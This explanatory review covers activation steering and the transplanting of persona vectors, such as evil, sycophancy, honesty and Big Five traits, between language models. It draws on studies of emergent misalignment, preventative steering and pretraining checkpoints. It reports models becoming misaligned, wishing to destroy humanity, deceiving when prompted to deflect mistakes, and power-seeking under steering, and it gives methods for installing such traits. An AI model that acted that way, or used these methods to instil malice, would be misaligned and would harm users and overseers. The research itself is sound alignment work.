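# Transplanting character traits between language models through activation directions

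## What a character direction is and what copying one means

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, computing long lists of numbers to choose each one. Many traits of a model's behaviour, such as flattery, malice or a poetic manner, correspond roughly to a single direction in those numbers. If a researcher pushes the numbers in that direction while the model runs, the trait tends to appear in the text, and if the researcher deletes the component along that direction, the trait tends to fade. Because the direction is also a list of numbers, a researcher can copy it from one model (the source) and add it inside another (the recipient), which is called a transplant. Installation means giving a model a trait it did not show, and removal means taking away a trait it did show.

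It isn't obvious that a transplant should work, or that a trait installed this way would last. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models, whose weights (the numbers learned during training, also called parameters) anyone can download. These models have 4 to 70 billion parameters. Few comparable experiments exist for the strongest commercial systems.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

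A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, of which GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, has 96. In a transformer, the design behind nearly every current language model, each layer takes the list as input, computes something from it, and adds the result to the list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers in the stream at one layer, for one token.

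Layers add to the stream, so whatever enters it stays until a later layer cancels it. An intervention at a single layer can therefore change a whole answer. A later layer can also add back a direction that a researcher deleted, so some experiments delete the direction at many layers at once.

Three numbers specify a point in ordinary space, and the difference between two points is an arrow with a length and a direction. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but lengths and angles work the same way.

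Traits can be styles, personas or value dispositions. Formality is a style of wording that a reader can usually recognise in a sentence or two. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, steer models towards it. A persona is a whole character with many habits that go together, such as the "toxic persona" that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. Corrigibility, meaning readiness to accept correction from people, is a value disposition. It is harder to test because it shows only in what a model chooses when something is at stake. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, included corrigibility among seven steered behaviours but measured it only through two-way multiple-choice questions.

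### Building a direction, adding it and deleting it

The simplest way to compute a direction uses two words. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activation on "Hate" from its activation on "Love". They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued the prompt "I hate you because...". The model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

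A single pair of prompts also differs in accidental ways, such as topic or spelling. Later work therefore averages over many examples, which gives the difference-of-means direction:

d = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

Raj used 900 pairs of answers to build each model's direction for sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), but only 204 for corrigibility. A direction is called a persona vector when the two sets of activations come from contrasting system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to build a persona vector automatically from a description of the trait.

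Two operations use the direction. Steering adds a multiple of it to an activation h, where the number α sets the strength:

h → h + αd

Ablation deletes whatever part of h lies along it. Let û be the unit vector along d, which is d divided by its own length. The dot product h·û (multiply matching entries, then sum) measures how far h extends in that direction, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

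h → h − (h·û)û

Suppose a made-up model has three numbers per activation, and its average activation is (3, 1, 0) with the trait and (1, 1, 2) without it. Then d = (2, 0, −2). Its length is √8, or about 2.83, so û is about (0.71, 0, −0.71). Now take one activation, h = (2, 5, 1). Steering with α = 0.5 adds (1, 0, −1) and gives (3, 5, 0). Since h·û is about 0.71, ablation subtracts (0.5, 0, −0.5), which leaves (1.5, 5, 1.5).

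| Activation | Numbers | Value along û |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral average | (1, 1, 2) | −0.71 |
| Trait average | (3, 1, 0) | 2.12 |
| h before any change | (2, 5, 1) | 0.71 |
| h after adding 0.5d | (3, 5, 0) | 2.12 |
| h after ablation | (1.5, 5, 1.5) | 0 |
| h moved to the neutral value | (1, 5, 2) | −0.71 |

The middle number stays at 5 because d has a zero there. The original h was halfway between neutral and trait, so adding half of d moved it to trait.

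Ablation set the value along û to zero, but the neutral average has a value of −0.71, so the ablated activation is still a quarter of the way from neutral to trait. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that zero has no special meaning here, since a model's ordinary activations can lie far from it. They delete the component and then add back the neutral average's component, as in the last row of the table. This correction matters in some models. One recurrent model they tested wrote nonsense under plain ablation but coherent text with the neutral value restored.

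Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so a prompt that already calls for the trait still ends up with more of it than a prompt that does not. Ablation instead brings every activation to the same value along û. Steering also has a strength to tune, while ablation does not, and this alone means that installing a trait can go wrong in more ways than removing one.

Comparing strengths across models takes some care because activations are much longer in some models and layers than in others. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of an activation at that layer. In the toy example, the added vector is about a quarter as long as h. The layer matters too. In Raj's experiments, the best layers were 35 to 52% of the way through two of Meta's Llama models and one Mistral model, but 63 to 70% of the way through Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B.

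### Why a copied direction can miss

Suppose a second toy model has learned the same features as the first, but with the first two positions swapped. Its trait average is (1, 3, 0) and its neutral average is still (1, 1, 2), so the right direction in this model is (0, 2, −2). Copying the first model's direction unchanged gives (2, 0, −2) instead.

The usual measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is 4/(√8 × √8) = 0.5. The activation that was (2, 5, 1) in the first model is (5, 2, 1) in the second. Adding half the raw copy gives (6, 2, 0) instead of the correct (5, 3, 0), because it raises the first number, which is unrelated to the trait, instead of the second, which is related to it.

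Real models can differ much more than this. As Elhage and colleagues explain, one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every weight matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. So two separately trained models can both perform well with different axes. If their axes differ by a random rotation, a direction copied unchanged from one to the other is no better than a random one. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.016 with the correct direction.

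There is direct evidence from small systems that the relations between words can stay similar even when their coordinates differ. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) compared two published sets of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers standing for words, across about 20,000 English words. The same word had an average cosine of 0.01 between the two sets. Describing each word by its angles to 300 reference words instead raised the cosine to 0.86.

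*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports the same for nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, whose residual streams differed by what looked like a uniformly random rotation. Steering vectors copied between them without adjustment had inverted effects, but they transferred when adjusted by a single rotation fitted on one batch of activations. Pythia-70m has 70 million parameters, and the smallest models in most transplant work are over fifty times larger, so this result is a good reason to expect trouble in larger models, but not proof of it.

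Sibling models are a much easier case. They share their pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and differ only in later training. Their axes are therefore identical at the end of pretraining, and later training usually moves the weights only a little. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, estimated a direction for malicious answers separately in the base and the instruction-trained lineages of Qwen2.5-32B, and the two estimates had a cosine of about 0.80. Part of that agreement came from directions in which all of the model's activations vary strongly, and correcting for this lowered the cosine to about 0.31. Siblings therefore share axes only roughly, and a direction copied unchanged from one to the other has a fair chance of working but won't match exactly.

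A raw copy may not be possible between unrelated model families. An activation has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5 7B, so a direction from one cannot be added to an activation in the other. Such a transplant needs a map from one model's activations to the other's, which *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), for example, fits on neutral text. Steering success in many models is therefore weak evidence about copying. Raj successfully steered four models, but built a new direction inside each.

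### Fine-tuning, adapters and emergent misalignment

Steering does not change a model's weights, and its effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so the new behaviour remains without further intervention. Character training is fine-tuning that aims to give an assistant chosen traits, values and manner.

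Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of compute and memory. An adapter is a small weight change trained on top of frozen weights, and *LoRA* (2021) introduced the standard kind. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA freezes the original and trains two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 32 and one of 32 by 4,096, whose full-size product is added to it. This means training about 262,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The 32 is the adapter's rank, and it limits the change in that matrix to 32 independent directions. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. People can attach an adapter to a model and remove it again, so it is a convenient way to package a trait.

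Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it with a set of 6,000 coding requests and answers. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the requests are ordinary, but the code in each answer contains a security hole, such as file permissions that are too loose, and no comment mentions it. After training on these examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to roughly 20% of questions unrelated to code. Some of these answers were misogynist, and some expressed a wish to destroy humanity. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

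Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect on GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on correct code did not produce it, so the cause is the flaws in the code rather than training on code in general. They then looked for what had changed using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features. The toxic persona feature mattered most. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. On this evidence, the narrow training largely amplified a character that the model could already produce.

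The effect is useful for work on transplants because the trait has a known cause, a rate close to zero in the untouched model, and a natural control in the same requests answered with safe code. The training method can also matter as much as the data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code, they got 3.4% misaligned answers with a rank-32 adapter and 0.3% with full fine-tuning.

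### How to tell whether the trait arrived

Adding a direction to a model that lacks a trait tests whether the direction is sufficient to produce it, while ablating the direction in a model that has the trait tests whether it is necessary. The two results can differ. A model may produce the trait along several directions, so it still shows the trait after one is ablated. An added vector may also produce the trait through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. A transplant tests sufficiency in the recipient, but it doesn't show how the recipient would have acquired the trait through training.

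A trait may have more than one working direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for five traits in two ways, once as a difference of means and once as the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the steered texts scored nearly alike. Their test compares the two steered outputs only with each other, so two weak vectors could also pass it. The result is still a reason to avoid calling any one direction *the* direction for a trait.

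Any large enough push disturbs a model and may well make it say strange or hostile things. The random control tests for this by adding a random direction of the same length. Raj tested 109 steering settings across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with some settings meant to strengthen a trait and others to weaken it. The learned directions moved the probability of the trait-matching answer the intended way by 12.4 percentage points on average, compared with 0.1 for random directions. Raj also tried two stricter controls. One used the same examples but swapped the "with" and "without" labels at random, and the other scaled random directions until they disrupted unrelated text as much as the learned ones did. Both had effects near zero, so the effect comes from the learned direction, not the size of the push.

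Those figures come from multiple-choice questions. Such scores are precise and easy to compute, but a direction built from lettered answers may encode the letter rather than the meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built directions from questions about whether some behaviour is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C), then reassigned the letters while keeping the directions fixed. With the original letters, the push towards the target answer measured 4.63 on their scale. Under the five other assignments, the target's original letter still gained between 3.00 and 4.13, while the intended meaning gained between −0.97 and 2.18. But Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter in a larger version of the test, and so did the four models taken together on a different dataset of social judgements.

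The alternative is to let the model write freely and have a judge, usually another language model, score the text for the trait. The two methods can give opposite results. When Gao and colleagues re-tested published directions on two Llama 2 models, the refusal direction had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no clear effect on written ones. The sycophancy direction did nothing useful on multiple choice but clearly increased flattery in writing. In Raj's free-text test, the sycophancy score rose as hoped, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering, on a scale from 0 to 4. Hallucination, the invention of facts, rose slightly with both negative and positive steering.

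Free text should count for more when measuring character because it is what users see, but its scores are only as reliable as the judge. Gao and colleagues checked their judge against human scores on 180 responses and found close agreement (a correlation of 0.93). Drake and Eberstadt agreed with theirs on 176 of 200. Raj did not check the judge against people.

As the strength rises, a steered model eventually stops making sense, so researchers set a limit. Wang and colleagues used the highest strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. Incoherent answers also affect how a trait's rate is calculated. If a steered model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are coherent and 10 of those are malicious, the malicious rate is 10% of all answers but 25% of the coherent ones. Drake and Eberstadt report the share of all answers as their main figure, while Betley and colleagues reported the share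 of coherent answers. Steering can also damage a model without making its answers incoherent. Raj picked strengths meant to lower scores by no more than 3 percentage points on any of three standard benchmarks, but accuracy on a mathematics test outside that set still fell by about 10 points on average. Most of the individual drops were too uncertain to be conclusive on their own.

### Depth

A trait can pass all these tests and still be fragile. Depth is how well a trait survives new formats, pressure to drop it, long conversations and later training. For example, a model is only shallowly malicious if it answers eight test questions maliciously but becomes polite once the user asks for a table or tells it to behave. A trait may survive one of these changes but not another, so each needs its own measurement.

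A steered trait may last through a long conversation because the software adds the vector again at every step, so its persistence is weak evidence about the model. Whether the trait carries over to new material is a fairer test. Raj built sycophancy directions from questions in one subject area and tried them in another. Among the nine cases with a clear effect in the original area, the median direction kept a little under half of that effect in the new one.

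Later training is the hardest test of whether a trait stored in a model's weights will last. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on harmless examples. The misalignment had spread to questions about money, power and human worth, but just 200 examples removed it.

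## Persona vectors: a trait direction built and used in one model

A transplant can be no better than the direction it copies, so it matters how well that direction works in its original model. Most recent work on character builds directions with a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues developed in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and presented in *Persona vectors* (2025). They used the open models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and focused mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

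### From a description to a vector

The method starts with the name of a trait and a plain description of it. A strong language model then writes the materials. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list the ones from their own use of the method, which are five pairs of system prompts, forty questions that give the trait a chance to show, and a scoring guide for a judge model. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other suppresses it. Half of the questions are for building the vector and half are for testing it. For the trait of evil, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, ask what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

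The model under study answers twenty questions under each of the ten prompts, giving 200 answers in total (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026, *Steering at the Source*). A judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, used such a judge to keep only the answers that showed the requested trait. This step matters because a safety-trained model may refuse to play a villain, and a refusal doesn't show the trait.

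The researcher then averages the activations over all the tokens of each answer and takes the difference of means between the two groups of answers. The activation on a single token depends heavily on that word, so averaging over the whole answer helps keep what persists from word to word, as a character trait should. However, Feng and colleagues recorded activations while the model was answering under the contrasting prompts, so their vectors may also partly reflect the instruction to play a role.

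This gives one vector per layer. According to Izawa and colleagues, Chen's team tried steering at every fourth layer and kept the most effective one. In Qwen it was layer 20 of 28 for most traits and layer 16 for hallucination, and in Llama it was layer 16 of 32. Raj found similar depths best for the same two model families.

Adding each vector to the model produced the corresponding trait. With the evil vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts. The sycophancy vector produced flattery, and the hallucination vector produced invented facts. Anthropic also used the vectors for monitoring. When a system prompt was about to lead to an evil answer, the activations extended further along the evil vector before the answer began.

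### Removing a trait after training, or keeping it out

Chen's team next built training sets that cause bad traits. One contained wrong answers to math questions, and a model fine-tuned on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Subtracting a trait's vector from the fine-tuned model's activations reversed the change in that trait, but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

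Their alternative, preventative steering, adds the evil vector *during* fine-tuning but not afterwards. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine because the added vector already pushes the model towards the evil behaviour in the training data, so training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. In the experiments, the models kept their good behaviour, with little or no loss on MMLU.

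A toy case shows how this can work. Suppose fitting the training answers requires a value of 3 along the evil direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the model towards 3. If the software adds 3 at every token, the model already fits the data and can stay at 0. If the software adds 5, training moves the model to −2 to compensate, and the model remains at −2 when the software stops adding 5.

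Grant and colleagues found that effective strengths are closer to the case where too much vector is added. They used adapters to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on strongly evil answers. The evil score was 91.7 without protection, 63.3 with the vector at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. A random vector of the same length as the strength-2 vector left 98% of the evil in place. At strength 2, the added vector made the model's predictions of the training text slightly worse, so it was supplying more evil than was needed to fit the data. The training signal along the evil direction also reversed, pushing the model away from evil instead of towards it. After training, the protected model's activations extended less far along the evil vector than the original model's.

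Preventative steering can therefore also remove a trait. Grant and colleagues took a model they had already made strongly evil and trained it further on the same evil data. The model ended 61 points less evil when they added the vector during this second round than when they didn't.

The protection has side effects that MMLU does not measure. In one test, Grant and colleagues put all the evil answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defence should not block. The unprotected model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, but the model protected at strength 2 wrote only 50.8%. The method was also weak against hallucination, lowering the score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

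Chen's team tried penalising the model during training for movement along the evil vector and found this less effective than adding the vector. Grant and colleagues tried a similar method, deleting the part of the training signal that lay along the evil vector at every layer and token. After one pass through the evil data, the model scored 89.6 for evil, against 90.0 with no intervention. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar null result from deleting a persona direction from the weight updates.

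Blocking a direction is much weaker than pushing along it. When Grant and colleagues forced the same part of the signal to point away from evil, the score fell to 0.5. When they forced it towards evil, the score reached 97.7 even on harmless training data, but the text became incoherent. Blocking is weaker because training can reach the trait through other directions, or move along the blocked one as a side effect of changes elsewhere. Pushing can also have the opposite of the expected effect. Drake and Eberstadt's model became more misaligned when it was steered away from a misalignment persona during training.

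### Which traits steer well

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with those from asking the same model to play the part. A judge scored the trait from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
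| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Their explanation is that steering can strengthen a tendency but cannot supply knowledge. A convincing imitation of Marie Curie requires knowledge of her life and of physics as well as her temperament, and adding one direction at every token is a poor way to supply that knowledge. Steering gave mixed results on formatting rules. It worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for writing in capitals.

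Tone is easier to steer than format. Zeng and colleagues tested steering on 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They call a trait natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points, and steerable if the score starts below 70 and rises by at least 10. They found 28 steerable traits in Qwen and 18 in gpt-oss. Exaggeration, sarcasm, rudeness, sycophancy and hallucination were steerable in both. The models differed more on general personality traits. Of the 19 tested, which included the Big Five, 16 were steerable in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss.

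Psychologists most often describe personality using the Big Five dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Feng and colleagues built a separate vector for each end of each dimension. Their scores depended a good deal on the starting point.

| Trait | Vector subtracted (−1) | No steering | Vector added (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 97.7 |
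| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 96.1 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 20.8 |

Adding the directions for calmness and dependability has little effect because an assistant already has these traits, but subtracting them weakens the traits considerably. Nervousness starts low and rises almost to the maximum when its direction is added. Self-interest barely changes, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. Safety training can't always prevent such increases, though, because Bas and Novak raised several misaligned behaviours, including power-seeking, above their prompted levels. In Feng's own tests, carelessness also rose from 2.8 to 96.2, even though few developers train models to be careless.

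The vectors are not fully independent. Feng and colleagues describe them as approximately orthogonal (at right angles), but their nervous and careless vectors point partly the same way. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) notes that other researchers found the Big Five directions to be dependent. A researcher who makes a model more nervous may therefore also make it somewhat more careless.

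The best evidence for values concerns honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, which are large models for this field. In each scenario the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and a system prompt told it to deflect when the user asked about it. Steering towards honesty raised Llama's honesty scores to between about 62 and 77, depending on the method. The same direction also worked in the game Among Us, where two impostors must lie to win. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to as much as 95%.

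This is a better test of a value than a questionnaire, because the steered players lost the game by being honest. But the models' ordinary training already favours honesty, so the vector was restoring a value that a bad prompt or incentive was working against. Feng's self-interest result suggests that installing a value that goes against training can be much harder.

A trait vector can work in a model even when it is hard to build from that model's own answers. gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil answers, so Zeng and colleagues had none to average. Adding a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model still brought out the trait in the original.

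### Lowering a trait without deleting its direction

*Not Neurotic Enough!* (Sheta) compares adding or subtracting a trait vector with ablating it, using the Big Five in small instruction-tuned Llama models. Only adding or subtracting the vector reliably moved traits both up and down. Ablation gave partial control at best, although many researchers expect removing a trait to be easier than installing one because deleting a direction requires no choice of strength. Agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably, while neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction. *The Steerable Self*, an abstract, reports a gain of about 25% from addition at the best layer. It has the same design and much of the same wording as Sheta's paper, so the two should probably count as one piece of evidence.

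The result is an exception to the idea that removing a trait is always easier, but only for ablation, since subtraction did lower the traits. The likely reason is that a Big Five dimension has two ends and no obvious "off" position. Ablation moves every activation to zero along the direction, and Marshall and colleagues showed for refusal that zero need not be the neutral value. If a model's activations all lie on the extraverted side of zero, ablation would make the model less extraverted, but if they lie on both sides, it would make introverted answers more extraverted and extraverted answers less so. Malice does have an "off" position, because an assistant without malice is the ordinary assistant.

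The neuroticism result also conflicts with Feng's table, where nervousness was among the easiest traits to raise. The models and vectors differ, so these results don't justify calling any trait steerable or unsteerable in general.

### Loss of coherence

Steering too strongly eventually lowers even the trait score. Across all of Bas and Novak's trials, steered text scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question, while prompted text scored about 88 and about 80. Many steered answers showed the trait but did not address the question.

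Izawa and colleagues measured how much coherence Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lost when traits were added or subtracted, using six personas. For all six personas in both models, coherence fell sooner and more steeply when they added a trait than when they subtracted one. This is good evidence that steering is more fragile when it installs a trait than when it removes one. Adding a trait pushes the model towards text it rarely writes, while subtracting one mostly brings it back to ordinary answers.

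MMLU scores reflected almost none of this. For five of the six personas, the score changed by no more than half a percent, even at strengths where the prose had already badly degraded. Chen's team did see MMLU fall, but they were subtracting vectors from models they had fine-tuned to behave badly, so the two results need not conflict. The loss in capability may also depend on the trait. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), the gap in task performance between the high and low settings was about 12% for openness and only 4% for neuroticism.

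Izawa and colleagues blame the place where researchers add the vector. The residual stream contains everything the model has computed so far, so a vector added there can also disturb information unrelated to the persona. They looked for a narrower target among the attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In each model, three heads in a single layer contributed most to all six personas. Switching off these heads and a few similar ones in other layers made the persona fade even when the system prompt specified it, while switching off random heads did not.

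Steering only the three heads did much less damage. For humour in Qwen, the average trait score achievable with coherence at 80 or above was 17.8 with ordinary steering and 60.7 with head steering. Head steering gave the best results in 20 of 24 comparisons, and most of the exceptions came from adding harmful traits to Llama. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because the heads might be better targets for some other reason. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, so the fix may be more complicated in larger models.

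### Different prompts and longer conversations

A steering vector can work well on average but fail on individual prompts. Braun (2025) studied Llama 2 7B Chat in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. A vector's effect varied from question to question, and earlier work had shown that it can reverse.

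Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences between the paired examples used to build the vector pointed the same way. It was also more reliable when the examples with and without the trait separated cleanly along the final vector. Where they overlap, a single direction probably describes the trait poorly.

Bas and Novak seem to contradict this, since they found no correlation between separation and success across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). But they measured separation as the distance between the two averages, while Braun accounted for the spread of the examples. Two averages can be far apart while the groups overlap heavily. The two studies also scored different kinds of output, free text in one and multiple choice in the other.

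Herbster and colleagues also tested steering in longer conversations, running 20 of five turns for honesty and 40 of ten turns for compassion. In each, one copy of the model played the user and a steered copy answered under a hostile system prompt. The trait lasted through the final turn, as expected, since the software keeps adding the vector. But with ordinary addition, the steered model repeated itself more than with the other methods, and its coherence declined over the ten turns of the compassion conversations.

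They then tried methods that check each token first and move its activation across a boundary only if it isn't already on the honest side. This kept the trait with less repetition, and the compassionate text stayed coherent. A good part of the damage seems to come from pushing tokens that didn't need it.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

Besides comparing two ways of building a vector, Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that many different vectors must work equally well, at least for small pushes at one layer. Let J be the matrix that records how much each of the model's output scores changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. Adding a vector v at strength α then changes the outputs by about αJv. Now take any vector w for which Jw = 0, meaning that the outputs ignore it:

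J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

So nobody can tell v and v + w apart by watching the model's behaviour. In the three-number toy model, suppose the output depends only on the first number minus the third. The trait direction (2, 0, −2) raises that output by 4, and so does (2, 7, −2), although the cosine between the two is only 0.37.

The proof holds only approximately, and less well as the steering gets stronger. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on the outputs for one prompt may affect them for another. To test the idea, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular directions to working vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The steered texts barely changed, with average differences of about 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random directions usually do little on their own. Braun found stronger evidence, since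 seven ways of phrasing the prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well.

A transplanted vector may have a low cosine similarity with the recipient's own vector and still work, provided the two vectors match in the components that the recipient's later layers use. But a component that the source model ignores may have unwanted effects in the recipient.

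### One vector against a whole prompt

Persona vectors are built from system prompts. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) ran a strict test of whether a vector could replace the prompt entirely, using Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, and personas several sentences long, such as an engineer or a counsellor. Xu removed the persona from the prompt and replaced the activation at the last prompt token with one that included the persona's contribution. Xu measured the effect using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-word probabilities are identical.

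With the replacement, the median divergence from the fully prompted model fell from 3.05 to 2.84. Even inserting the exact activation from the full prompt only reduced it to 2.64, and replacing the activation at several layers at once was no better.

A second experiment shows why. Xu left the persona in the prompt but subtracted its contribution at that same last token. Words typical of the persona still appeared in 15 of 24 answers, compared with 16 with no intervention and one when Xu deleted the persona's text. As the model writes, its attention heads keep attending to the persona's description, so changing one position leaves most of the influence intact. This fits Izawa's finding that a few attention heads carry much of a persona.

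However, Xu changed only one position, while ordinary steering adds the vector at every token of the answer. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against replacing a prompt with a single local edit, but weaker evidence against persona vectors as normally used. Xu's personas also depend on content, such as an engineer's talk of "single point of failure". Bas and Novak found steering weakest for characters that depend on knowledge.

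Feng and colleagues offer the best defense of steering. Their method scored 9.60 on PersonalityBench, and supervised fine-tuning scored 9.61. The benchmark, from *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024), has about 90 questions for each Big Five trait. Each describes a situation, and the model answers in its own words, which is a fairer test than multiple choice. The result is good evidence that steering can make a personality show in free text about as strongly as fine-tuning does.

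The benchmark measures how strongly a trait shows, not its depth. Feng and colleagues also built a test with changing situations, using 100 dialogues with eight scenarios each, and their method won up to 91% of comparisons. In that test, however, the model reads a description of the character before every reply and picks new steering strengths to suit the situation, so the description partly accounts for the result.

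*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) built Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B that shifted the model's answers to personality questionnaires, but other context in the prompt could easily override their effect. A near-perfect score on PersonalityBench is therefore weak evidence that a steered personality would be as robust as a trained one.

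## Directions from early training checkpoints used in the finished assistant

The easiest transplant is between two versions of the same model. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training, and a few publish them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) uses the published checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to test how early persona vectors appear and whether the early ones still work in the finished assistant.

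An early checkpoint goes through much more training before it becomes the finished assistant. Pretraining runs to about 6.1 trillion tokens and produces a base model, which continues text but isn't yet an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists three stages of post-training after that: fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the first two stages, reports 2.1 million examples for fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for preference tuning.

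### Persona vectors in the first 0.22% of pretraining

A base model can't reliably follow a system prompt, so Moskvoretskii's team had it continue stories. Each prompt described a character called Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite, and ended with an opening such as "If Alex was asked to explain how a computer works". Each of the four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) had 100 prompts, made from 20 openings and five ways of describing Alex. GPT-4.1-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 100, and the team discarded those that were incoherent or didn't show the requested trait. They then steered at layer 16, or layer 20 for humour, and tested on 20 new openings with no description of Alex.

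The checkpoints at 4 and 8 billion tokens gave no usable vectors, because their text was incoherent or showed no persona. At 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22% of pretraining, three of the four vectors worked. Adding them to that checkpoint raised evil by 9.7 points, sycophancy by 12.1 and impoliteness by 16.9. At 21 billion tokens, the steered model wrote of business competitors that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them". The humour vector began working later and stayed weak, with a gain of only 5.3 points even at the end of pretraining.

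The directions may exist even earlier, since the method can't find them until the model writes coherently. Random directions and vectors built from shuffled labels had effects near zero at the five checkpoints where the team tried them, so the gains don't come from just perturbing the activations. The sizes of the gains are less certain. The sycophancy gain was 42.5 points at 415 billion tokens but 13.6 at 3 trillion. Human raters agreed with the judge in 91% of comparisons, but they compared only pairs that the judge had scored far apart.

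### Different versions of the same persona

The vectors turned towards their final directions throughout pretraining, with most of the change early on. The evil and impoliteness vectors moved in parallel, which suggests that the two traits overlap inside the model.

The content of the model's evil continuations also changed somewhat. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted them by the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, retaliation for a wounded ego, harm in the name of an ideal, and sadism. Sadism became more common early in training, but the overall mix stayed fairly stable. In the sycophantic continuations, indirectness (not addressing a problematic view directly) became less common.

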